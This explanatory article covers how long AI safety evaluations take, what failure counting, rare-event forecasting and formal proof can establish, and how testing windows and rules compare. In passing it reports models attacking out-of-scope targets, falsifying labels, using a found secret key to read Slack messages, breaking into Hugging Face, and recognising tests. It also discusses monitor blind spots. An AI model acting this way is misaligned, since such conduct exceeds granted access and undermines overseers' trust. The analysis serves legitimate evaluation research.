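# What can be established about the safety of a new AI system in weeks, and what takes years

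## How much time a new model gets, and what makes evidence slow

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, release new ones every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February 2026, a little over ten weeks later. Before a release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It also tests whether the model's safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring) withstand attempts to misuse it, and whether the model behaves badly, for instance by deceiving users. Developers can answer some of these questions within days, but others take months of work or depend on events that happen only once large numbers of people use the model.

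The version under test is often not the version that people later use. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and an outside evaluator may get one from days or weeks before the final version. Some outside evaluators are government bodies, like the UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio tests abilities relevant to biological weapons.

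At release, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Much of what the public knows about the outside evaluators' work comes from these cards, and they can change. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it on three later days that month.

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, based on evidence that others can check. "This model is safe" is too vague for assurance, because nobody could say what evidence would count against it. Anthropic made a more useful claim about Claude Fable 5.1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whose skill is the bottleneck for new weapons. It released the model with the biological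 safeguards it had already used for Claude Fable 5. A critic can question the kind of user, the kind of weapon, the safeguards in place and how sure the company is. If the safeguards were removed, the claim would be about a different system, and someone would have to test it again.

A model's safety depends as much on how it is used as on the model itself. The UK institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions left open whether the internet was in bounds, the model went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500. No single rate therefore describes how often Astra attacks things it should leave alone. In one of its amendments to the card, OpenAI warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across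 settings.

### The record of testing windows

A testing window is the time an evaluator has with a model before its release. Developers and evaluators only sometimes disclose its length. The blogger miclchen collected the disclosed lengths in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, mostly as quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so readers who need verified figures will need the originals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives one more figure, and the most recent comes from the Astra card.

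| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Less than a week each | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen, quoting the system card |
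| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen, citing the system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | miclchen, quoting the system card |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days, two of them with high-throughput access | OpenAI |

METR had the longest access listed, three weeks with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. At the other end of the range, Apollo had three days with Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in so short a time were weak evidence either way.

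This record is unrepresentative because many models went through outside tests whose length nobody has published, and it is hard to say in which direction it is biased. An evaluator short of time has a reason to publish the length as a caveat on its results, while a developer that allowed very little time has a reason to omit it. The published numbers are also imprecise. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives the length of METR's work as 15 days, while METR's own report gives three weeks, perhaps because one figure is in working days and the other in calendar days. An evaluator that receives a model seven days before launch also has less than seven days to test it.

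Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers say their windows are shrinking, and that they sometimes get days where they used to get weeks. The table is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because its rows cover different evaluators with different aims. Some windows were already short in September 2024, when METR had six days with o1-preview. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported longer time frames in some recent evaluations, but found that evaluators still commonly got days rather than weeks.

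Testers also complained about problems that limit what they can do with each day of access. Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps the number of requests on it, so they hit the limit before they can run a large evaluation. Bigger tests also use more computing time, and the cost of building a good benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has become prohibitive for some. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so an evaluator has "to stay on their good side" and is in a poor position to demand another week.

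Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, raised a different objection, that the testing window comes at the wrong time. In July 2026, during safety testing and before any release, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, a check just before public launch comes too late for some risks. Moving outside tests into the training period would also give evaluators more calendar time. But they would be testing checkpoints further from the final model, so some findings would still need confirming at the end.

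### What the rules provide

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as adequate time for most systemic risks and most evaluation methods (Appendix 3.4, as quoted by miclchen). Systemic risks are the code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, also uses 20 business days, which it describes as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

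No evaluation in the table lasted 20 business days. METR's three weeks on GPT-5 come to about 15. The four weeks between its first checkpoint and the release come to 20, but the public record doesn't show whether METR kept its access to the end. The 20-day figure is also less firm than it looks, because companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. With more than a few days, they write, evaluators can design methods for the particular model, debug them, and run them again when a result looks odd. The developer must provide staff to oversee the evaluation and may have to release the model later. A proposed scale of audits, the AI Assurance Levels, likewise ties stronger conclusions to longer and deeper access.

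The United States took a narrower approach. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for early government access. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no power to license models or to hold up a release.

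Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so the European and American periods are about equally long. But the European figure is a minimum for most kinds of evaluation, while the American one is a maximum for one kind. A model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the American framework. The American period also ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public can use it.

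Little more is known about how the framework works. A White House official said that the government had completed it by the August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents even though the document is unclassified. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. That is a serious defect if the aim is assurance, because a classified test may tell the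 government a good deal, but everyone else has to take the government's word for the result.

For a few weeks in the autumn, the American process also threatened to reduce the time available for British testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reported on 25 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic had by then already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Had the practice lasted, the institute would have had to test models between the end of the American tests and the release, or after the release. The practice seems to have ended quickly. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, relayed an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had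 dropped the request. Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had commented when the story appeared.

### Four sources of delay

Turnaround time is the calendar time between an evaluator's first access to a model and a usable finding about it. It consists of building the test, running it, waiting for people or events, and checking the result independently. More computing power makes running the test much faster and building it somewhat faster. It doesn't shorten the wait for people or events, and it speeds up checking only when that means running the same test again.

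An evaluator can build a test before the testing window opens, and almost has to when the window is only three days. Problems arise when the existing tests are no longer adequate for a new model, or when someone wants to know something that none of them measures. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

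Money can also be an obstacle. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

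Computing power helps with some of the work of building tests. For its hacking exercises with Astra, the UK institute used other language models to simulate the network, generating a plausible reply to each of Astra's commands, so it didn't have to build a real network and a real software repository for Astra to attack. Someone still had to decide what to test and what would count as an attack.

Running the test is the part that responds best to computing power, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a test needs *N* runs, each lasting *t* hours, and the evaluator can keep *k* of them going at once. The whole test then takes roughly

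*N* × *t* / *k* hours, and never less than *t*.

Apollo made 10,000 ordinary runs and 20,000 control runs in a single task with Astra. If each had lasted ten minutes (an invented figure), running them one at a time would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 30 weeks. Running 200 at once would have taken 25 hours. A cap on requests can therefore slow an evaluation greatly, because it limits *k*, the number of simultaneous runs, and even an evaluator with plenty of money for computing can't get around it. This is also why OpenAI recorded that Apollo had high-throughput access for only two of its three days.

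The lower limit of *t* matters more as models take on longer jobs. Running more copies in parallel doesn't shorten a task that takes a model a day, and if the evaluator later finds a mistake in the set-up, that day has been wasted.

Some evidence comes only from people, who have to be found, briefed and given time to work. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. For GPT-4o, outside red teamers (experts who try to make a system fail) worked from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after the model's release on 13 May. Adding people helps up to a point. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 and still spent several weeks on it. More hardware can't shorten an experiment that follows volunteers through two months of laboratory work.

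Events are even less predictable. The UK institute based its new test for Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It could not design that test until the attacks had happened and become known.

Someone then has to check the result. On 22 September, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. OpenAI found the error itself, and rerunning the evaluation was presumably enough to fix it. Other doubts are harder to settle. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered in its written reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only targets it believed were fake, the finding would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave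 in the real world. The institute could not tell whether this was the case, and was still running follow-up experiments when the card was published.

Checking by a second party also requires access, which computing power cannot provide. Apollo could not compare Astra's reasoning with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model just before it, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication depends on stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using a model after newer ones replace it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, so a three-month replication begun on the day Opus 4.5 was released would have finished after Opus 4.6 was already out.

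## What counting failures and proving theorems can establish

The quickest way to get evidence about a new model is to run it many times, count how often it does something bad, and work out what the count implies about future use. For the worst kinds of behaviour the count is often zero, and how strong that evidence is depends on the number of runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose that on each run the model fails with some unknown probability *p*, and that the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is then

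(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. By convention, the evaluator rules out any *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the borderline case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The borderline rate, or 95% upper bound, is therefore

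*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 such runs, the bound is about 0.1%, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many runs. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The same arithmetic limits what a vaccine trial can reveal about rare side effects.

For example, OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, and an automated monitor graded the model's conduct from 0 to 4. Level 4 means that a bad action seems to be part of a broader plan of the model's own that conflicts with what people want from it. No task received a level-4 flag, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/54,218, or about 5.5 per 100,000. If users gave Astra ten million such tasks a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, a failure rate at that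 bound would produce about 550 level-4 incidents a day. The test cannot distinguish a model with that failure rate from one that never takes level-4 actions.

Less extreme failures are easier to measure because some occur during testing. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or 63 per 100,000 tasks, and the 95% upper bound is about 84 per 100,000, only a third higher than the observed rate. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks. If the tasks are independent, the reduction from Sol to Astra has a rough 95% interval of 30% to 69%. A test of this size therefore supports the claim that Astra draws fewer serious flags than Sol on this kind of work well, but gives much weaker support to any claim that the very worst behaviour won't happen in use.

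### Why more testing does not settle it

Engineers who certify aircraft software met this problem decades ago. The usual target for a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft is at most about one per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets such a target. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

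Littlewood and Strigini also put the point in terms of prediction. Suppose an evaluator starts out with no idea of the failure rate, treating every value as equally plausible, and then observes *t* hours without a failure. The chance that the next *s* hours are also free of failures is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A month of testing without a failure thus gives only even odds that the next month will be clean too. For Astra, 54,218 clean tasks would give about a 0.5% chance that the next ten million are all clean. These estimates are too low if there are good reasons to think the failure rate is zero or close to it, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the count.

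An aircraft's control software has to run in real time with realistic signals from its sensors, so test hours are expensive. A language model can run in as many copies as there is hardware for. Three billion one-minute trials, shared among 100,000 copies, would take 30,000 minutes per copy, or about 21 days. That would fit into the 20 business days in the European code of practice, and three billion clean trials would give a bound of one failure per billion trials. Time therefore no longer makes the claim infeasible, at least for short tasks. Trials of an hour each, to match the aircraft figure, would take the same 100,000 copies almost three and a half years.

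The claim still fails if the trials don't resemble future use, and a small difference can be enough. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labeling data, and checked for deliberately false labels. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate with that prompt. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about eleven times that bound.

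Testers can't sample how people will use a system next year. People give a more capable model new kinds of work, and attackers look for weaknesses the developer didn't test for. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Three billion independent trials are also hard to find. An evaluator with OpenAI's 54,218 tasks could run each one about 55,000 times, but this would only measure the failure rate on those tasks very precisely. If one task in 50,000 contains something that triggers the failure every time, there is about a one-in-three chance that the collection includes no such task, and then no number of reruns will reveal the problem. Near-duplicate tasks also reduce the number of independent trials. If the tasks came in groups of ten so alike that the model fails on all ten or on none, the collection would provide only about 5,400 independent trials, and the bound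 would be ten times higher.

Independence matters for layers of protection too. If a trained refusal, a filter and a monitor each miss one attack in a thousand, together they miss one in a billion only if they fail independently. An attack that disguises its purpose well enough to fool one safeguard may well fool the others. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying failure rates for aircraft backup programs written by separate teams. Showing that the programs fail independently takes about as much testing as showing their combined failure rate directly.

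Finally, someone or something has to notice the failures. If a monitor catches only a fraction *s* of them, a clean record of *n* runs gives a bound of 3/(*n* × *s*). OpenAI reports that only false alarms and artificial test cases have ever triggered level 4, so the fraction of real cases the monitor would catch is unknown. The bound for Astra rises to 11 per 100,000 if the monitor would catch half of them, and to 55 per 100,000, or about 5,500 incidents a day at the supposed volume, if it would catch one in ten.

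Larger tests also make false alarms a problem. A monitor that wrongly raises the alarm once in a million runs would produce 3,000 false alarms over three billion trials, and people would need 750 hours to review them at 15 minutes each. Some failures are also invisible at the time. For example, a subtle flaw in a program the model wrote may do no harm until months later.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

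Counting failures also loses information. A model may refuse two requests for a dangerous recipe, even though it would comply with one of them once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures that don't appear in a small test. They call the chance that a given query produces the bad output the query's elicitation probability.

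1. Draw a sample of queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query. The evaluator can sample many answers and count the bad ones or, more cheaply, compute the probability that the model produces one particular harmful text.
3. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*.
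5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query among *n*.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues argue that their scores should follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail becomes a straight line when plotted this way.

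Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and that one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, here three quarters. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have about a 0.6% chance of producing the bad output, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. An evaluator who tried each of the original 1,000 queries once would probably not have seen the bad output.

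Jones and colleagues also combine the forecast probabilities into an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the bad output:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The total risk from many queries can be high even when each query is almost harmless. In one set of experiments, no single query reliably produced the dangerous information, but someone who kept asking could bring their chance of getting it as close to certainty as they liked.

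The tests used Claude models from 2024 and 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If those two numbers describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was under 0.02, however, so most of the large misses involved very small probabilities. For a safety decision, underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

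In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half. They also forecast how often different instructions from developers would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options. These forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. But the questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and the researchers caution that a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

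The method requires only computation, so it can fit into a short testing window if the cap on requests allows. Its main advantage over the rule of three is that an evaluator can see risk rising before the first failure. It still depends on representative test queries, because it assumes that they come from the same source as later ones, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. A line fitted to ten points also varies with the sample drawn, and those points may not reach far enough into the tail for the theory to apply.

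How far the forecasts extrapolate also matters. The experiments covered at most a factor of 1,000 between the number of tasks in testing and in use. Astra's assumed daily volume of ten million tasks is 184 times the 54,218 tested, which is within that range, but a year's volume is about 67,000 times as many, which the experiments did not test. The researchers suggest also running the forecasts on real queries during deployment, which would shorten the extrapolation and reduce the mismatch between test and use.

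### Borrowing evidence from earlier models

A new model usually has predecessors with long records, which may help to bound its failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol also drew no level-4 flag in its 54,218 simulated tasks. If Astra and Sol had the same failure rate, and the two sets of runs were independent, an evaluator could pool them into 108,436 clean trials and halve the bound to about 2.8 per 100,000. A more careful evaluator might count each of Sol's runs as only a tenth of a run, which would lower the bound from 5.5 to 5.0 per 100,000. How far the bound falls depends on this weight, so the evaluator needs to justify it.

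Reliability engineers have a cautious way of handling this, called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an evaluator wants to be 95% sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three this takes 300,000 clean runs. Now suppose that experience with similar systems has already made the evaluator 90% sure that the rate is no more than 1 in a million. The method takes that one belief and assumes the worst about everything it leaves open. If the system is good, its rate is exactly 1 in a million. If it is bad, its rate is only just above 1 in 100,000, where testing has the most trouble exposing it. After *n* clean runs, Bayes' rule then gives odds in favour of the good system of

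9 × *e*^(0.000009 × *n*) to 1.

The odds start at 9 to 1 (the 90% belief) and reach 19 to 1 (95%) after about 83,000 runs, so the prior evidence cuts the required testing by more than two thirds. But weak prior evidence doesn't reduce testing when used this carefully. If the evaluator had started out only 50% sure, the same calculation would require about 327,000 runs, slightly more than the rule of three does.

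A starting point of 90% can be reasonable for a new frontier model if the new system differs from the old one in a small and known way, for instance when a developer puts another filter in front of an unchanged model. It is much harder to defend between generations. In the labelling task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, a roughly 200-fold drop from one model to the next. In the simulated coding tasks, most kinds of bad behaviour also became rarer from Sol to Astra, but OpenAI found that searching for login credentials became more common.

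Evidence from older models is least reliable when those models lacked the ability to fail in the way that matters. Astra is the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A weaker model that never broke into a well-defended network may not have known how, in which case its clean record is very weak evidence about Astra. A developer can also accidentally spoil old evidence by training a new model on the cases that earlier models got wrong. The new model will pass tests on those cases whether or not the underlying fault is gone.

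### From testing to proof

For ordinary software, there is a way to find rarer bugs without a proportional increase in computing. *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes a testing technique from Theorem, a software verification company. The bug was in the step that picks the likeliest candidates for the next word of Claude's answer. With ordinary random testing, finding a bug that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much computing. Theorem's technique also reasons about the program's structure, and the company says the effort then grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds a fixed amount of work.

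Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. Engineers write a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of what a program must do, and a mathematical description of the machine that runs it. They then prove, step by step, that the program meets the specification on the machine as described, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. The proof covers every possible input within the stated limits.

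The classic example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of code at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Extending the proofs to other hardware has also been slow. The verification company Proofcraft (2026) announced in August that seL4's security proofs were complete for AArch64, a common type of processor, more than two years after it finished the first part.

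Language models have made this much faster. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). In a joint project by Anthropic and Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, 22 October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*).

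Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test runs a program on random inputs to try to make it crash, so it can only show that the program did not crash on the inputs it received. Each theorem states that the compiled program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude had to repair bugs in some of the libraries first, and it could not prove some of the targets.

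The two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years, shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The proofs for the 123 libraries, which took a few weeks, show that certain programs don't crash, but a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A fairer comparison with seL4 is a Google DeepMind project on the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves that Signal's own code provides several of the protocol's central guarantees, including that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.

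That took four weeks, according to a Wired article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). The researchers also tried the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, and it correctly failed to verify them, which is some evidence that the proofs establish the right properties. For software with a clear specification, then, formal proof now takes weeks rather than years.

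### What a proof leaves out

A proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. The 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Chaudhuri and colleagues list these as trusted, and the checker won't find mistakes in them. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a RISC-V processor, a simplified version of Linux and a program that does one thing at a time. Far more real computers use x86 processors, which are harder to describe mathematically (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

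Bugs can also occur in code that the proof doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* is about a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. The proved code produced no memory errors in 105 million test runs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the tests found two bugs, both in parts outside the proofs. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which every Lean program depends.

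The hardest part is writing down the right statement to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a researcher who gave an AI system the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system translated the claim into formal language but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the theorem covered no cases and the false claim became provable. The paper also cites a test in which AI-written descriptions of real software were almost always correct in form but matched the code only about 46% of the time. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this risk by working on the compiled program itself and taking their specifications from existing tests.

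No such specification exists for the behaviour of a frontier model. Engineers could prove that the software running the model multiplies matrices correctly and never crashes. But that proof would hold for any set of weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model does, including weights that make it help with a bioweapon. To rule that out, someone would have to define "helps with a bioweapon" as an exact property of a string of text. This is difficult because a paragraph on growing bacteria that is harmless in a homework answer may also be the missing step in someone's plan for a weapon.

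Even with a definition, the proof would have to cover billions of numbers that no engineer chose for a purpose, whereas the programmers who wrote seL4's 8,700 lines of code knew what each function was for. Researchers have proved narrow numerical properties of far smaller networks, such as that slight changes to an image cannot change the label the network gives it. These results fall far short of a proof about what a frontier model will do in an open-ended conversation.

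Proofs can still help with safety by limiting what a model's actions can reach. Proofcraft's result means that, under its listed assumptions, one program running on seL4 cannot access another's information without permission. This would also hold for a program controlled by an AI model, however capable or badly behaved the model was. No amount of behavioural testing can give that assurance, but its value for safety depends on which permissions people grant. In one of the simulated tasks, someone asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. OpenAI reports that Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Proofs that the service and Slack were free of memory errors would not have prevented this, because the key was valid and the software did what its designers intended. To prevent it, someone would first have had to decide that the model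 must not have access to that key.

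## Tests of what the model can do

How tightly a developer has to restrict a model depends on what the model could do without the restrictions. Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to measure this. The evaluator picks an ability that would make serious harm easier, such as breaking into company networks or troubleshooting failed virology experiments, and tests how close the model is to having it. Evaluators often switch the safeguards off first, because attackers may later find a way past them.

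### From a threat to a verdict

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause the harm and what currently stops them. Developers turn such scenarios into capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

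Evaluators can't test a model's hacking on a real power grid, so they use stand-in tasks. The simplest are questions with known answers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, and building one is slow. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reported that experts spent five months on the hardest range at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). One kind of task is rarely enough. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, warns that a model's results can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

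Evaluators next try to get the model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. They try different instructions and settings, give the model extra training, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, manage files and recover from errors. They tune these methods on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, since tuning on the test tasks would inflate the score. How far they should go depends on the attacker in the scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice among large AI developers, recommends testing versions of the model with fewer refusals, because even attackers with few resources can get around refusals.

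Scoring is easy when the model either captured the flag or didn't. For open questions, another model usually grades the answers against a guide that experts wrote. Successes also need checking, because a model can sometimes earn the score without doing the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The evaluation should take about a day, but in practice the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people review the suspicious runs, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

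Finally, someone has to compare the scores with a threshold written in words. If the new model consistently scores below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, that can settle the question in days. This method doesn't work for a model that is better than all its predecessors. For such models, the Forum describes testing a particular skill that attackers are held back by lacking, often with human experts as the standard, or simulating a large part of the attack from start to finish. It concedes that one of the hardest parts of the work is deciding what score would show that the model removes a real obstacle for attackers.

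Published turnaround times cover only some of these steps, so the entries marked "estimate" are rough guesses.

| Step | When the material exists | When someone has to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Hours, to check that it still fits (estimate) | Weeks or months with specialists (estimate) |
| Task set | Ready at once | Five months for the UK institute's hardest range (Faisal) |
| Elicitation | A few days with a tested scaffold (estimate) | One to two weeks for work specific to the model (AISI) |
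| Running and scoring | About a day in theory, one to two weeks with set-up, repairs and review (METR) | Extra days or weeks to write and test a grading guide (estimate) |
| Comparison with the threshold | Days, if an older model is the yardstick (Frontier Model Forum) | Up to a couple of weeks for a test of one skill, longer for a simulated attack (Frontier Model Forum) |

To save time, AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Only a worrying or surprising result would lead to slower work by specialists, which can take several weeks. If the automated tests missed an ability, the slower work would never start, a weakness AISI acknowledged as an open question.

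### What a failed test leaves open

If a model breaks into a test network and the evaluator rules out cheating and accidental help, the evaluator has established that the model can do it. That finding may take only a few hours, and no later failure can overturn it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have needed a better prompt, another tool or more attempts, so the evaluator can only report that nobody found the ability with the effort made.

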